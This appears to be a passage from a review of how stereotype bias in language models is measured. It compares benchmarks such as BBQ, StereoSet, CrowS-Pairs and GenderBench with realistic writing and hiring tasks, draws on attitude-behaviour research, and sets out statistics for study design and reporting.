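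Unlike most stereotype studies, the design keeps the same scenario at every level and uses 25 versions to check whether a result depends on particular words. But its levels differ in several ways at once, because the higher ones add background, constraints and explanations, and the highest adds further facts. A stereotype study based on this design would need to add one kind of detail at a time.

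### What a model's internal activity can show

When a model shows less bias on one test than on another, it may have lost the stereotyped association, or it may not express it in that setting. Researchers often can't tell which from the model's answers alone, but they can also look at its activations as text passes through its layers, the successive stages of its processing.

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations to tell whether a BBQ-style passage ended with the correct answer or a stereotypical wrong one. The classifiers worked best in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers then estimated how much each layer's activity affected the model's answer and found the largest effect in the final layer. The two peaks were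 between 36% and 53% of the model's depth apart.

The distance shows that a stereotype doesn't necessarily affect the answer most in the place where a classifier can best detect it. This is partly expected, since the final layer directly produces the answer. The classifiers may also have learned to spot answers that contradict the passage, which would make them a test of comprehension more than of stereotypes.

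Removing a piece of information from a model is a stronger test than reading it. Tumurchuluun and colleagues switched off features, which are patterns of activity that they had linked to stereotypes. With one set of features for Llama, bias fell in 62.5% of the tests, but for disability, switching off features increased bias on average. With two of the other sets, the average effect was close to zero. A feature that responds to a stereotype may help the model to repeat it, or to recognise and reject it.

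Other removal experiments have also had conflicting results. D'Souza found neurons in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B that distinguished stereotypes from anti-stereotypes, but switching them off hardly changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026), suppressing selected neurons did reduce stereotyping. Neurons may contribute to stereotyping even if switching them off has little effect, because a model may store the same association in several places.

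Wu and colleagues found attention heads, components that pass information between words, whose activity predicted the groups' hidden scores, with rank correlations of up to 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. Shifting the activity of these heads made the model's writing warmer or colder, or changed how much it focused on competence. The model therefore holds information about warmth and competence in a form that can affect what it writes. The internal edits in the hiring tests showed that race affected the interviews, but this experiment doesn't show that the model uses information about warmth or competence in any particular decision.

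Evidence from inside the models suggests that safety training leaves stereotypes in place, even where the models don't express them. Yahia and colleagues disrupted the words that identified the group, which weakened the models' preference for stereotypes, and then restored the original activity at one point at a time. Activity copied from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and copying in the other direction also worked. Similarly, *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the neurons linked to bias in Olmo 3 7B hardly changed position across eight stages of post-training. These were small models, and the first experiment used sentence probabilities, so larger chatbots could differ.

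The same method could test the effect of detail. Researchers would copy a model's activity from a detailed prompt that produced a biased answer into its processing of a general prompt that did not. Suppose the general prompt then produced a biased answer, but copying activity from a neutral prompt of the same length had no such effect. This would mean that the model could still use the association, but the general prompt alone had failed to bring it out. If nothing changed, the test would be inconclusive, because the researchers might have copied the wrong part of the activity.

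## What can a fairness benchmark validly claim?

A benchmark score supports conclusions about the kind of question in the benchmark. It supports wider conclusions only if separate evidence shows that benchmark scores are related to the model's behavior elsewhere. For gender bias in language models, most of the evidence suggests that results on different tests are only weakly related, even when the tests cover the same stereotypes. A good score on general statements about women and men is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat female and male job applicants alike.

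Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what researchers say it measures. Ecological validity is the degree to which the test resembles the use they draw conclusions about. For example, asking a model whether women are good leaders may measure a stereotype well but look nothing like hiring.

### Matching the measure to what it should predict

Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to predict people's behaviour from their attitudes. By the late 1960s, at least 45 studies had compared the two, and the correlations were rarely above 0.30. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, reviewed the research and found strong correlations only when the attitude and the behaviour had at least the same target and action; the setting and time could also match but didn't have to. According to this correspondence principle, a measure predicts best when it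 is as general or as specific as what it is meant to predict.

The best evidence comes from studies that varied only how well the measures of attitude and behaviour matched. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of eight such studies. Attitudes to a specific behaviour correlated at 0.54 with whether people did it, accounting for about 29% of the variation. General attitudes to the person or thing involved correlated at only 0.13, accounting for less than 2%.

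General attitudes do better at predicting general patterns. In a study of religion, people reported which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. Their attitudes to religion were mostly poor predictors of any single behaviour but had correlations of 0.61 to 0.71 with the total. Each behaviour also depends on other things, such as whether someone has money to donate or lives near a church, and these partly cancel out in a total. If the attitude has an average correlation of *r* with each of *n* behaviours, and the behaviours have an average correlation of *c* with each other, its correlation with the total is

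*r* × √(*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*))

With *r* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.08, the correlation is 0.48 for ten behaviours and 0.67 for a hundred.

The same could be true of models. Claude-Sonnet-5's ratings of Chinese regions did little to predict whom it would trust with an important matter, but that was a single task. Its ratings might still predict the average of a hundred varied decisions about people from those regions. Learning about one decision, such as hiring, requires a test of that decision.

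A study of hair and race shows that a closer match between test and judgment doesn't always improve prediction. In *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji (2021) asked White Americans about Chastity Jones, a Black woman who lost a job offer in Alabama because she refused to cut off her dreadlocks. Participants also took two timed sorting tests, one measuring their preference for straight over curly hair on Black women and the other their preference for white people over Black people. Under the correspondence principle, the hair test should better predict whether they sided with the company.

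In a study with 507 participants, the hair test significantly predicted the outcome and the race test narrowly missed significance, but their effects were similar (0.12 and 0.09 on a standardised scale). In a preregistered study with 978 participants, both tests were significant, at 0.12 and 0.10. Kurdi and colleagues found no difference between the two tests when they pooled their data. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) cites this research as an example of a specific measure predicting better than a general one, but the pooled results don't support that.

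Direct questions about whether dreadlocks and afros make women look less professional, competent, caring or attractive were much better predictors, with effects of about 0.4. Kurdi and colleagues had no equally direct questions about Black people in general, so we can't tell whether these questions predicted better because they were about hair or because they were direct.

### Choosing a probe to fit the question

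Morehouse and colleagues apply the principle to language models. They start with two results about gender and occupations that seem to conflict but can both be right, because one study measured associations between words and the other measured evaluations of applicants. In the first, models consistently paired men's names with jobs such as surgeon and women's names with jobs such as nurse. In the second, a model gave similar scores to men's and women's résumés of comparable quality.

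Their framework, EcoLevels, sorts probes into three levels:

| Level | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | Links a group with a trait or role, with no further task | Fill the blank in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" |
| Task-dependent decisions | Answers a defined question about an artificial scene | Say which of two children is bad at math |
| Naturalistic output | Does something that a real user might ask for | Write a reference letter for a student |

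Morehouse and colleagues' levels of abstraction describe the task, not the amount of detail. In one association-level probe, the model has to give ten words to describe Joseph, a 20-year-old male doctor, which is a fairly detailed description. The boundaries between levels are also blurred. StereoSet counts as an association test and CrowS-Pairs as a decision test, although both present a stereotype and its alternative. Morehouse and colleagues acknowledge that sentence completion is especially hard to classify.

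Researchers first decide how broad the project is, such as whether it covers one social category or several. They then write a precise research question and decide whether to study a model's underlying associations or risks to users. Finally, they choose probes that fit these decisions and resemble the task in question. A probe's realism, or ecological validity, therefore depends on the task being studied. A test of which person "she" refers to in a sentence has high ecological validity for a study of how models interpret pronouns, but low validity for a study of hiring.

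Morehouse and colleagues apply these steps to 24 probes of gender bias. To test whether models link occupations with gender, they keep the 12 association probes, remove those that use sentence completion or mention other traits, and choose two of the remaining six. To test whether models could disadvantage job candidates, they start with seven naturalistic probes and choose those about interview answers, cover letters and résumés. Earlier studies had found strong bias with the probes chosen for the first question and no significant bias with some of those chosen for the second. Two researchers studying "gender bias" could therefore reach opposite conclusions only because they asked different questions.

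One objection is that researchers should skip this classification and test the model on the intended task. Morehouse and colleagues agree if the model has one narrow use. A general chatbot has far too many uses to test, so researchers need some idea of which results carry over. EcoLevels leads to four predictions:

- Tests at the same level agree with each other more than tests at different levels do.
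- Associations follow real-world figures, such as the share of women in each occupation, more closely than the other levels do.
- Models differ most on probes that safety training is likely to have targeted, such as those about elections or job applications.
- Bias is weaker for prominent categories such as gender and race, and in high-stakes settings such as hiring, because developers have worked on these most.

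Several studies bear on these predictions, although their designers had other aims.

### Do short tests agree with realistic ones?

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared a short test of gender and occupation with three longer writing tasks. In the short test, they gave the model a phrase such as "accountant is" and measured the probability that the next word would be male ("he", "boy") or female ("she", "girl"). In the longer tasks, the model wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an accountant who uses a product, or a paragraph about an accountant for people learning English. They used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female, and generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each writing task.

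They calculated three scores from the share of male and female results. Neutrality is the average size of the gap between the two shares, so a higher score means less neutral. Skew is the average male share minus the average female share. The stereotype score is the average share that fits the occupation's majority gender minus the share that doesn't. Two invented models show why all three are useful:

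| | Stories about male nurses | Stories about male engineers | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model Y | 10% | 10% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Model X follows the stereotype, while model Y writes mostly about women whatever the job. They get the same neutrality score.

The next table shows how well the short test's ranking of seven real models matched the ranking from each writing task.

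| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Using the short test to pick the least biased of three sizes of Llama 2 would have given the right answer in three of nine comparisons, the number expected from guessing. Using it to pick from all seven models would have given the wrong answer in all nine, but random guessing would also do that about 25% of the time.

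Seven models are too few to show that the short test is useless. A correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. The short test may also be unusually poor, since "accountant is he" is unnatural English. When Lum and colleagues tried ten wordings of each task on the Llama 2 models, scores varied more in the short test than in the writing tasks. They conclude that no evidence yet justifies using standard benchmarks in place of realistic tests. Their results support this conclusion but don't show that every short test fails.

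Results on the three writing tasks also correlated weakly with each other. The average correlations were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18, no higher than those between the short test and the writing tasks. This is weak evidence against the prediction that tests at the same level of description agree more, because so few models were tested. It also means that a realistic test isn't necessarily a good guide to other uses. The developer of a bedtime-story app, for example, would learn little from the user profiles.

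### Why two similar benchmarks disagree

Benchmarks can disagree even when they have nearly the same format. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compared the gender items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs using about 20 versions of four older models, including BERT. The correlation between the two benchmarks' rankings of the models was only 0.33.

Some of the items were faulty. One paired "Her mother was very nurturing" with "Her mother was very masculine", which changes the trait but not the gender. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar rewrote such items so that only the gender changed, and removed those they couldn't repair. This raised the correlation to 0.45.

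They then sorted the remaining 410 items by type of stereotype. Roles and behaviours, such as who washes the dishes, made up 53.5% of CrowS-Pairs but only 22% of StereoSet. When they gave each of four types equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.67. An invented example shows how the mix of items can matter this much:

| | Score on traits | Score on roles | Benchmark with 75% traits | Benchmark with 75% roles |
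|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 50 | 65 | 55 |
| Model Y | 50 | 66 | 54 | 62 |

The benchmarks agree about both models' scores on traits and on roles, but they rank the models in opposite orders.

The improvement in the real data is less certain than it looks, because many of the 20 versions were variants of the same model and so aren't independent evidence. Equal weighting also makes 22 of the 187 CrowS-Pairs items, those about personality and physical characteristics, count for half of the score. The correlation was 0.79 for items about personality but only 0.30 for roles and behaviours, so even two sets of items on the same kind of stereotype can give quite different rankings. Still, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar rightly conclude that a low bias score on one benchmark doesn't prove that a model is fair, because another benchmark might find bias that the first one missed.

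### The same models on fourteen probes

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 14 probes of gender bias. The probes produce 19 measures, which Pikuliak converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. The table shows the lowest and highest result among the models for some of these measures.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
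| Gap between men and women in hiring decisions | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Agreeing with stereotypes when asked directly | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Giving stereotypical answers to BBQ questions | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Attributing statements such as "I am emotional" to the stereotypical gender | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Giving characters the stereotypical gender for their occupation | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Average of all 19 measures | 0.13 | 0.17 |

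The models' average scores are almost the same, but a single model can do well on one task and badly on another. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.00 on BBQ and 0.62 on the characters.

We can also use the published scores to check whether the measures rank the models alike. Stereotyping in the characters had a rank correlation of 0.38 with BBQ scores, which could be due to chance with 12 models. It had a correlation of −0.71 with attributing statements to the stereotypical gender, so the models that stereotyped least when asked about men and women in general tended to stereotype most when they invented a person. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest score for the statements (0.11) and the highest for the characters (0.84). These results show that a general probe can rank models in nearly the opposite order from a more concrete one. They don't establish a general rule, because this pair of measures is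 one of many possible comparisons, and the statements concern traits while the characters have occupations.

The hiring results fit the prediction that bias is weaker in high-stakes settings, but not the prediction that models differ most in areas targeted by safety training, because all 12 models had hiring gaps close to zero. Perhaps every developer had already removed the bias that this probe can detect, which would explain why the models barely differ. But Pikuliak usually used only one prompt template per probe, and the near-zero gaps may not hold for other templates. Karvonen and Marks found that models with small gaps under a simple hiring prompt could have large ones once the prompt described a real employer.

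The prediction about real-world figures needs a different kind of test, in which researchers compare each probe's results with the actual share of women in each occupation and see whether the association probes come closest.

### When models get nearly every answer right

A benchmark can also become too easy to be informative. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus gets 99.7% on BBQ. Scores that high can hardly distinguish one good model from another, and they leave a new version of a model almost no room to improve.

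Le Jeune and colleagues tested what models write when nobody asks them about stereotypes. They prompted 23 models to write short stories. Each prompt specified one of 79 facts about the main character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Across ten languages, this produced about 650,000 stories. Other AI models then recorded the character's remaining features, such as religion, education and occupation.

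Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association if a feature was at least twice as common among characters with the given fact as among all characters, and the difference was statistically significant. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. They classified 118 of the 784 associations found across all languages combined as harmful. Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 of these. All of them disproportionately gave nonbinary characters jobs in the arts, and ten disproportionately made rich characters Jewish.

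These counts show that stereotypes appear in the stories of models that do well on BBQ, but not how often a reader would come across one. Rich characters were about 3.5 times as likely to be Jewish as characters in general, but this could mean 7% of rich characters compared with 2% of all characters, which would leave 93% of rich characters not Jewish. The counts also don't show whether the models stereotype more than human authors do.

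All but one of the researchers work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, so they have a commercial interest in showing that older tests are inadequate. They have published the stories, ratings and code, which lets others check the results.

Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the models to rate how harmful the associations were. Every model rated some of its own associations as harmful. Recognising a stereotype is evidently a different ability from avoiding it in a story, and BBQ is closer to a test of recognition. The models rated gender stereotypes as more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful. This fits the idea that developers have concentrated on prominent categories, although the ratings measure judgments of harm, not the amount of bias in the stories.

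### The case for each kind of probe

General probes are short and cheap to run, so researchers can cover hundreds of groups and repeat the same items on every new model. They also measure something that matters in itself. If a model tells users that people from a certain region are lazy, it demeans those people, whether or not it would ever reject one of them for a job. General probes are the closest match for claims about how a model describes groups.

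Concrete probes are better evidence of how a model treats people. A company that wants to screen résumés with a model should test the model on résumés, with the instructions and job descriptions the company will use. But each test covers few situations. A result for technology jobs in California may not hold for nursing jobs in Ohio, and the weak agreement between Lum and colleagues' writing tasks suggests that researchers can't assume it will. Realistic prompts are also longer, so they cost more to run in large numbers.

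When a general and a concrete probe disagree, neither has to be faulty, because they may measure two different things. But they may also disagree because one or both are unreliable. To find out, researchers can split each test's items in half and see whether the two halves give similar results. If they do, the test is measuring something consistently. The correlation between two tests can then be corrected for their unreliability:

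corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the first hair study, the hair and race tests correlated at 0.28, with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.66. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.41. It would have been close to 1 if both tests had measured the same attitude, so unreliability alone can't explain the disagreement. If both reliabilities had been only 0.30, the corrected correlation would have been 0.93, and the tests could have been measuring the same attitude badly.

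### A design that separates models from levels

Researchers can test whether the level of description changes which model looks fairer by giving every model the same scenarios at every level, in several wordings. In a general item, the question might be whether women or men are better at drawing up a budget. In the concrete version, it would be whether Anna or Mark is better at it, given that they have the same job and equally good records. Both versions would offer the stereotypical answer, its opposite and "no difference". A full study would also include a version with only the names.

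Let the score be the share of stereotypical answers minus the share of opposite answers, so that 0 is neutral. Suppose that two models get these results:

| | General | Concrete | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A minus B | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |

The averages are equal, but model A is less biased on the general items and more biased on the concrete ones. The model-by-level interaction measures how much more the added detail changes one model's score than the other's:

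(0.60 − 0.20) − (0.40 − 0.40) = 0.40

To estimate how certain this figure is, researchers calculate the same difference separately for each scenario and see how much it varies. Let σₛ be the standard deviation of the true difference between scenarios, and σₚ the standard deviation between wordings of the same scenario. With *n* scenarios and *k* wordings of each, the standard error of the average is

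√((σₛ² + σₚ² ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.7 between scenarios (σₛ) and 0.9 between wordings of the same scenario (σₚ). With 40 scenarios and five wordings of each, the standard error is about 0.13, so a mean score of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.66. With only one wording per scenario, the standard error would be 0.18. Doubling the wordings to ten would reduce it only from 0.13 to 0.12, while doubling the scenarios to 80 would reduce it to 0.09. Several wordings are necessary because a paraphrase alone can shift a score, but beyond a certain point adding scenarios reduces the error more. Treating the 200 wordings as 200 independent scenarios would make the result look more certain than it is.

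An interaction can occur without a reversal in the ranking. If model B had scored 0.10 on the general items and 0.20 on the concrete ones, the interaction would be 0.30, but model B would be less biased at both levels. To claim a reversal, researchers need to show that A is better at one level and worse at the other. If the two levels contribute equally and independently to the uncertainty in the example, the interval for A minus B is −0.38 to −0.02 on the general items and 0.02 to 0.38 on the concrete ones. Both intervals narrowly exclude zero.

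A reversal in the models' ranking is also more robust than other interactions, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove it. By contrast, if one model's score rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and another's from 0.40 to 0.80, the second rises by more points, but both double. Whether detail affected the models differently then depends on whether the change is measured in points or as a ratio.

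With more than two models, researchers can fit a regression with terms for model, level of description and their interaction, letting the effect of detail vary between scenarios. If leaving out the interaction doesn't make the predictions worse, and the estimates are precise, an abstract test may be enough to rank the models. If the predictions do get worse, researchers need to report the results for each level separately.

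An overall average is still possible, but its weights depend on how people will use the model. If concrete decisions make up 90% of that use, model A's weighted score is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56, compared with 0.40 for model B. A simple average assumes that both kinds of use are equally common and important, which researchers have rarely checked.

### What to report with a score

Readers can judge what a score means only if they know what the model had to do. Anyone who publishes one should state:

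- which groups and traits the items cover, and whose stereotypes they reflect
- what each item tells the model about the person and the situation
- the answer options, the scoring rule and the neutral score
- the model version, settings, language and date
- how many prompts produced a refusal or an answer that couldn't be scored
- the result at each level, with its uncertainty and the number of scenarios and wordings
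- which real use the score is supposed to predict, and the evidence that it does.

Reporting both of model A's results would be more useful than calling it "moderately biased, with a score of 0.40", which describes neither level. The model favoured the stereotype by 20 points in general questions about women and men, and by 60 points when choosing between two equally qualified managers. The report should add that the 60-point figure comes from 40 invented scenarios in English, and that nobody has yet compared it with the model's decisions about real applicants.
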